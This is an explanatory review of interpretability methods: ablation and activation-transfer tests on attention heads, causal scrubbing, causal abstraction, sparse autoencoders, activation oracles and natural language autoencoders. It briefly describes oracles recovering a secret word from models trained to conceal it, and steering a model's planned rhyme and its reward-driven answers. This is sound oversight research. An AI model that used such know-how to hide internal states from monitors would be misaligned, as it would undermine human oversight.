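share repaired = (damage from removal − damage remaining after the repair) / damage from removal

In Qwen's arithmetic questions, restoring the most selective head repaired all the damage when done at the answer positions, but only 2% when done in the prompt. The head evidently supports the answer late, so it is a poor candidate for the part that determines which operation to perform. It was also not specific to arithmetic by at least one measure, since removing it changed 9.2% of Qwen's arithmetic answers from right to wrong, but up to 10.0% of the answers in another family.

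### A head that passed three tests and failed the fourth

In Qwen, questions about clock times produced a much better candidate, a group of five heads. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to these questions by 1.875 nats, which reduces its probability to about 15% of the original. The largest drop on any other family of questions was 0.486 nats, which leaves about 62%.

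The most selective head in the group was in the first layer. Restoring its activation at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at answer positions. The head therefore contributes mainly before the model starts to answer, as we would expect if it carried the choice between addition and subtraction.

Quirke then took the head's activation from a question that required adding hours and put it into a matched question that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as likely. Without a control, this increase is not enough to show that the head had transferred addition.

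However, the same answer-shifting effect appeared when the two questions asked for the same operation. In that control, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.338 nats. The switch from subtraction to addition therefore added nothing to the effect:

1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129 nats

Other answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the activation carried the general context of the source prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, whose only input is the tokens and their positions.

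Eight of the heads and groups that Quirke reports in detail had at least 70% of their damage repaired from the prompt, and all eight failed the transfer test. They came from five of the model-and-family combinations, and the table shows one from each.

| Model and questions | Share repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 | The same-operation control changed more |
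| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | −0.21 | The change was in the wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | 0.95 | +0.126 | A matched control moved the answers at least as much |

A value slightly above 1 means that the repair left the correct answer a little more likely than it was in the intact model.

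These results show that a head can be necessary, decodable and repairable without carrying a reusable operation. They don't show that the heads have no role, since removing them causes damage. They also don't show that the models have no reusable representation of the operation, because it might be in the MLP blocks, the residual stream or a larger group of heads. Quirke reports the transfer effects without complete confidence intervals, which matters for the smaller differences.

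### Could the transfer test have detected a real operation?

A negative result means little if the test can't detect a transferable state, so Quirke tried the method on two cases where one was known to exist.

A function vector is an average activation from worked examples of a task, and it can make a model perform that task elsewhere. In Qwen, adding such a vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite, adding the same vector never succeeded. So the method can detect a state that fills in missing information, which is easier than overriding an instruction.

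The other case was a tiny transformer with two layers of four heads. Quirke trained three copies from scratch on addition and subtraction, using only the last digit of the result, and all three learned the task perfectly. One copy stored the requested operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding the difference between the two operations there overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, up from 4%, while the strongest random control reached 33%. The other two copies had no such strong carrier, so Quirke couldn't use them to check the method.

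Neither case involves a head whose output is known to override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. The transfers might therefore have failed because the test was not sensitive enough. This explanation is more convincing for the heads that had no effect than for Qwen's clock-time head, where the patch clearly changed the output, but regardless of the operation.

Quirke also looked beyond attention heads, using questions of the form (a ± b) × c in Qwen. A direction in the residual stream clearly separated prompts with a plus from those with a minus. Adding that direction never produced the answer for the other operation, in 32 attempts to switch plus to minus and 32 to switch minus to plus. For each switch, the true success rate is below 10.9% with 95% confidence. But for one of the two switches, the intervention barely affected the output, and there was no positive control at that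 layer.

### Is transfer a fair requirement?

A component can have a role even if copying its activation into another prompt doesn't change the answer. Suppose three heads jointly determine whether a model adds or subtracts. Each contributes +1 on an addition prompt and −1 on a subtraction prompt, and the model adds if the total is positive. On a subtraction prompt, the total is −3. Replacing one head's activation with its value from an addition prompt raises the total to −1, so the model still subtracts.

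Quirke requires a successful transfer both to exceed its controls and to change which answer ranks highest. The example shows that the second requirement is too strict for a head that shares its role with others. The first is still reasonable, and the head in the example would meet it, because an activation from another subtraction prompt would leave the total at −3 and only a change of operation would move it. Qwen's clock-time head failed both requirements. Moving all five heads in its group together also failed to exceed the control, raising the log-probability by 1.328 nats for a different operation and 1.600 for the same one.

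A role can also depend on context in ways that make it inappropriate to transfer activations between prompts. The Duplicate Token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit mainly pass on the position of a repeated name, so their activations can have the wrong effect when transferred to a sentence with a different word order, even though the heads do the same job in both. Quirke reduced this problem by matching the wording and format of the two prompts, but matching cannot remove every difference.

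Transfer is therefore a fair test of only some claims. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a closely matched prompt should favour addition. Quirke's results support a different claim, that the model needs this head while reading questions about time, which doesn't imply that transfer will work. Some components do pass a transfer test. When Lindsey and colleagues moved the "California" features into the prompt about Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

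### Testing a whole account with causal scrubbing

Tests of single components don't show whether several role descriptions fit together. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing a complete account of how a network performs a task. Researchers specify what each important part computes and which other parts it depends on. The method then swaps every activation that should be interchangeable if the account is correct.

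In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition is true. Part C and the third number don't matter. Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- A's activation can be swapped between them, because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
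- B's activation can't be swapped, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
- D's activation can be swapped, because at least one condition is true in both.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as it can, choosing randomly among the permitted inputs. If performance falls, the network was using information that the hypothesis left out or described wrongly.

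Redwood tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Under this hypothesis, two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that the parentheses are correctly nested throughout. Redwood scored the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct labels are shuffled. The hypothesis scored 88% when it specified these roles and how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead specified the roles and how the third head gets its information, and 72% when it specified all of these.

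The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, and so has more chances to be wrong. A hypothesis that permitted no swaps would score 100% but explain nothing. The percentage is therefore meaningful only relative to how much the hypothesis specifies, and it doesn't measure how much of the network someone understands.

The method was most informative when it showed that an explanation was incomplete. Induction heads continue repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In a two-layer language model, a simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. Redwood Research revised the explanation, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the score rose to 86%. Some increase was expected because each revision allowed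 more information through.

A high score supports the claim that performance on that dataset depends mainly on the information and routes in the hypothesis. The test can't distinguish between two features that always occur together. If every text about Texas in the dataset also mentioned oil, either label for the component would pass. A false account can also score high. For example, leaving out heads that suppress the right answer can raise performance and hide the damage from other omissions.

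Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples. He considered the method's negative results its main contribution and said they had led the team to stop working on interpretability. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. These judgements concern the whole research programme and don't undermine the more limited finding that the simple induction account was incomplete.

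### Building a substitute by hand

Researchers can also test their understanding of a component by building a replacement. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They worked out how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine to form the curve detectors, then used the same ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the originals did.

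The circuit has about 50,000 weights. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, inserting the hand-built neurons into the original network "(mostly)" recovered its performance. This is a stronger test than matching responses to artificial curves, because the rest of the network must be able to use the hand-built neurons' outputs on real images.

A successful replacement shows that the described mechanism is sufficient for the role, but it doesn't prove that the original works the same way. For example, in a network that computes |x| as 2·relu(x) − x, we could substitute relu(x) + relu(−x) without changing any output. For the curve detectors, the reconstruction shows that the described method can produce the right responses, and the evidence that the original uses it comes mainly from studying the original's weights.

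An imperfect replacement is harder to interpret, because the description might be wrong or the replacement might be incomplete. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* points out that the hand-built circuit worked in greyscale and that its creators hadn't put much effort into the experiment. It suggests replacing a neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons, instead of copying the original architecture weight by weight. This would test the neuron's role without explaining its original mechanism. If the network performed just as well, we would know that the function captured what the network needs from that neuron on the tested images.

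### Networks with a known algorithm

In all these cases, researchers have to test an explanation without knowing the correct one. They can avoid this by testing their explanation method on a network whose algorithm they chose in advance. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, builds such networks by converting short programs into transformer weights.

For example, a program might calculate what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence "a x x b", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block can mark each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head can then average the marks up to the current position. A method for finding roles should find that the block marks the letter and the head takes the average. If it gives another answer, researchers know the method is wrong, which is harder to establish directly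 in a trained model. Jonas and Kording used a processor, and Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations, for the same purpose with other methods.

A method's success on a compiled network is weaker evidence for it than failure is against it. Compiled networks usually keep each variable in its own set of coordinates, while trained networks often mix many variables in the same coordinates. A method might work only when the variables are kept separate. Training a small network on a simple task produces more realistic weights, but then the algorithm is no longer known in advance. Quirke's three copies of the addition network all learned the task perfectly, yet only one stored the operation in the compact form that the transfer test needed.

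A compiled network could still provide the control that Quirke's study lacks. Researchers could write a program in which one head must carry the requested operation, compile it into a network, and move that head's activation from one prompt to another. If the operation failed to transfer even in that network, the negative results in Qwen, Llama and Mistral would be much less informative.

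## Can incompatible descriptions pass the same tests?

A description that passes a test may have rivals that would also pass. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if the available data could determine its value. If we can measure only x + y, for example, then x isn't identifiable, however precise the measurement. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

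Several explanations of the same network can be true together. One might cover how it adds numbers and another how it names capitals, or one might be more detailed than the other. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

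### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and which neurons carry them out. XOR can be written as many different formulas, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

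They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They listed every sub-network, deleted everything outside it and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from a formula and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Of 56 possible formulas they tested two, and found 159 placements that passed every swap. Both formulas had perfect placements.

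A network with only two hidden units shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1:

u = relu(a + b)

v = relu(a + b − 0.5)

output = 3u − 4v

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could say that u detects "at least one input is 1", because it is 1 or more in that case, and that v detects "both inputs are 1", because it reaches 1.5 only then. The output is 1 when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. We could also say that u detects "both inputs are 1", because it reaches 2 only then, and that v detects "at least one input is 1", because it is above zero whenever that is true. Both accounts fit every activation in the table and give the right output, but they differ on what u does.

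A swap can distinguish these two accounts. Suppose only one input is 1, and we replace u with its value from a run in which both are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which counts as 1 if we treat any output above 0.5 as 1. If u detected "both", the output should have changed to 0. The first account correctly predicts the output for this swap and for every other combination of u and v that swapping can produce.

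Interventions can therefore eliminate rival descriptions, but the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed intervention tests. Some of these placements may be less incompatible than the definition implies. If a later layer copies u, we can locate "at least one input is 1" in either layer, and both are real stages of the same computation. Such copying wouldn't explain why two different formulas both had perfect placements.

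When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer competing explanations than a network trained only on XOR, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

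### Matching a network to an algorithm

The algorithm-first search relies on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, researchers choose an algorithm with intermediate variables, along with a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. They then make matching interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network, and measure accuracy as the share of interventions for which the outputs agree.

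*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating each variable in the network requires a condition beyond agreement, which assigns each variable its own separate group of network parts. Networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations first and look for the groups among the transformed coordinates. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a rotation of the activations.

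Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the transformation can be any reversible function, however complex. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
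3. In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the exact input can always be recovered from the activations. A complex enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and select activations that produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the map can perform the algorithm's entire computation itself, a perfect match needn't be evidence of how the network solves the task.

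The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one.

The experiment used the "Mary and John" task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The candidate algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. A flexible map reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-weight models, which never learned the task. In practice, then, a match doesn't require the fifth assumption.

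### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed the 410-million-weight model's learning much more closely than flexible maps did, reaching near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. But the restriction can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compared two pairs of vectors, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while a flexible map worked almost perfectly in all three. A conclusion that the network loses or transforms the information by the third layer would therefore depend on the choice of map.

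Linear maps are a sensible default if we have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But networks seem to store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues couldn't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were also linear.

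Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so it had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further restrictions: giving each variable a separate group of parts, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. These restrictions make it harder, but still possible, to construct a map designed to pass.

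### Different lists of features

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for the components themselves. If there is one correct list of features, autoencoders should converge on it as they get larger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature made the reconstructed activations more accurate, the smaller autoencoder had missed information that the feature captured.

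One comparison used autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The larger one had some features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues classified a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports that about 35% of the features were new, although its count for this pair is 657 of 1,536, or 43%. The share depends on the threshold, which they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". But 628 of the 657 improved the reconstruction when added individually, so most contained information that the smaller autoencoder lacked.

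A list of features can be incomplete even if every feature on it is correct. The larger autoencoders have a different problem, which is that many of their features combine simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to rebuild a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". Autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, so training favours the nine-feature list even though that list contains no new information.

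Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

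The label "responds to Einstein" can still be accurate, but the results are evidence against the claim that it also names one of the network's basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features, whereas Leask and colleagues had matched 94% of features between same-sized autoencoders on GPT-2. The two studies used different models and autoencoders of very different sizes, which may explain some of the gap. The autoencoders' design may also contribute, since Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders varied more between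 runs than an older type.

### Rival groups of neurons in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively tested small groups of neurons in three models. Each question required two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer to the final one ("Simba" to "Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

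Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, which a researcher might conclude carry the intermediate answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer. The full group changed the preferred answer for 28 combinations of model and question, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on their own.

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Two such subsets can be part of the same mechanism. If every neuron adds a little to the score for "Simba", any subset that adds enough will change the answer. The neurons' effects did roughly add up, with a simple sum explaining 84–90% of the variation across subsets. It would then be more accurate to say that all of these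 neurons contribute than to name any four.

Differences between circuits can be misleading in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. All the circuits were for continuing a repeated sequence, but some came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, as if the models had specialised mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

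When the researchers tested the circuits on each other's prompts, they found no reliable evidence of specialisation. Connections that seemed specific to one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of prompt also produced different circuits. The extraction method removes connections one by one, so when two are interchangeable, small differences can determine which one remains.

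Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their circuit tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use memorised answers after another. In six of these models, ablation had already shown that the two rules depended on different components, and the circuit tests also detected the difference. Their negative result for Pythia covers connections between whole components, so individual features or token positions may still be specialised.

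### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis appeared to find active regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result to the convincing explanations that researchers, including Heap and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues, have obtained from networks with random weights.

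The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means that a random network would rarely give such a good result.

Comparing a trained network with randomised copies can change the conclusion. In every layer of BERT, probes predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, it distinguished only the middle layers. The other layers may still encode parts of speech, since the test measures only what training added.

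Beating a random network doesn't rule out rival explanations of the trained one, and the paper calls this test a low bar. It attributes the remaining ambiguity to two causes. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the data, as when a flexible probe can succeed in many ways. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. This calls for more varied interventions.

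A tiny network illustrates overdetermination. It copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output is still correct if we set either unit to zero and keep the other, so "A produces the answer" and "B produces the answer" both pass the usual circuit test.

We can separate the circuits by setting A to 1 when X is 0. The network now outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

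More generally, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, including what would happen under an intervention. The error of an explanation e is:

L(e) = average over the chosen questions of the gap between the network's answer and e's prediction

Researchers would state in advance which questions they are asking, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. An explanation is then identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If some of the allowed explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions may rule some out but can't add any, so asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique. Researchers would also report their uncertainty and any explanations they couldn't rule out.

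### Do researchers state their assumptions?

An intervention supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. Economists routinely state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and in *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. None of the 30 papers they audited had a section dedicated to these identification assumptions.

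That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and could easily have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the results don't show how common the problem is across the field.

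A smaller audit provides better evidence because it covered the main texts of ten papers, though only one person coded them. None of the papers had a section dedicated to assumptions, but six discussed some of them, and researchers can be careful about their assumptions without giving them a separate section. In five papers, the coder judged that the researchers had used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions.

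### Is any valid explanation good enough?

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian version of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network.

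This works if the rival descriptions agree on everything we want to know. Someone who needs a small circuit that continues repeated sequences could use many of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits. But in the network with two copies of X, someone who believed that A produces the answer might try to disable the behaviour by removing A, and the output wouldn't change. Their explanation predicts normal outputs perfectly but fails as a guide to controlling the behaviour. Whether a rival description matters therefore depends on the intended use, and a test has to include the kinds of intervention the user plans to make.

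Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. This helps against very flexible maps and probes, which can fit almost anything. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation of their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. With two identical pathways, choosing the simplest circuit gives a wrong answer, because the circuits with only A and only B are equally simple and both are simpler than the circuit with both units, which is the only one consistent with the interventions.

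Researchers could instead report every explanation that passes the tests, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. This would show the uncertainty, but 45,543 interpretations of a network with six hidden neurons are too many for anyone to read. In a language model, researchers can't list all the candidates.

Researchers can still report what the descriptions known to pass have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In nine of Yavuz's 13 more confident cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron, which makes the shared neurons better candidates for a specific role. But common parts can't replace a description of the alternatives. The circuit with only unit A and the circuit with only unit B share no units, so a report of their overlap would be empty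 and would omit the useful finding that either unit is enough.

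## Can a model be trained to put internal states into words?

Researchers base labels and circuit accounts on evidence about a component, such as the texts that activate it or the effects of removing it. They can also give an activation to a language model and have the model describe in words what the activation contains. The description usually covers the whole residual stream at one token of one input, whereas a label is meant to hold for a component on every input. Like a probe's result, the description concerns what the activation encodes, not whether the network uses that information.

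### Questions with known answers

The earliest methods need no training. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into a run on another prompt. They write the second prompt to make the model explain the activation. This relies on whatever ability the model already has to interpret an activation in an unfamiliar place.

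Later in 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models for the task, which they called LatentQA. They generated conversations in which a chatbot followed a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The trained model receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a much wider mixture of about a million examples. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and it starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, each placeholder receives one of the activations, v, rescaled to match the length of the vector already there:

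new vector = old vector + (length of old vector) × v / (length of v)

The right answers come from three sources:

| Training task | Example question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction that researchers gave the chatbot |
| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in existing datasets |
| Context prediction | Which ten tokens came before this? | The text itself |

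Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word wasn't in the prompts, and the oracles' training hadn't included activations from a retrained model. An oracle produced the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

Secrets make a good test because an oracle might otherwise reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing benchmarks, a model given only the input text and the question did just as well without the activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, so the answers weren't in the text. Accuracy on questions about that person's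 favourite food or sport was low, but oracle training raised it from 5% to about 14% for open models, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time.

Oracles are often wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In one test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read the tokens just before a model answered A or B and had to predict the answer. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

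All three kinds of training answer are facts that researchers already have, and nobody has known correct answers for what else an activation contains. The question also gives the oracle a hint. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian can produce a plausible answer while using little information from the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions and answers. They worked at Anthropic and published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from the model whose activations they describe:

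- **The verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activation in place of one token's vector. It writes a few short paragraphs.
- **The reconstructor** is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing the activation, and a learned linear map turns its final state into a guess at the original activation.

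The training goal is to make the guess close to the original. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, both lists of numbers, then:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To compute the squared error, we subtract the two lists, square each difference and add up the squares. For h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), this gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so the method ignores the original vector's length.

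Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at a random point and writes what a language model would probably be attending to there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. After that, the two models train together without summaries:

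1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a guess, and the explanation's reward is the negative of the squared error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of explanation that earned a higher reward. Ordinary gradient training would not work here, because the verbalizer affects the error only through the words it happens to choose.
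4. The reconstructor does train in the ordinary way, by regression, with the explanations as inputs and the true activations as targets.

Nothing in the loss requires readable text. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled words while the reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer therefore also pays a penalty for drifting from its earlier style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this penalty as a measure of how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. Roughly:

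verbalizer's objective = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × (distance from the warm-start verbalizer)

A larger β keeps the writing closer to Claude's summaries but makes reconstruction worse. Anthropic also took the logarithm of the error, which doesn't change the ranking of an activation's explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

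If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much computation as the one before. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

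The explanations also became more informative. The researchers tested whether a reader given only the explanation could work out facts the researchers already knew about the text or the model's behaviour. The reader did better as training went on, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

### Changing a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

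In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans such rhymes at the line break. The natural language autoencoder's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that Opus 4.6 does the same.

The researchers tested this by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, used the difference between the two reconstructed activations as a steering direction, and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. One completion changed from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse".

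The steering worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", but some lines became incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning, so the choice of layer may be part of why it failed on Opus 4.6.

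Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the direction might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, a user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did, even though neither edited word names a number. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and it did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

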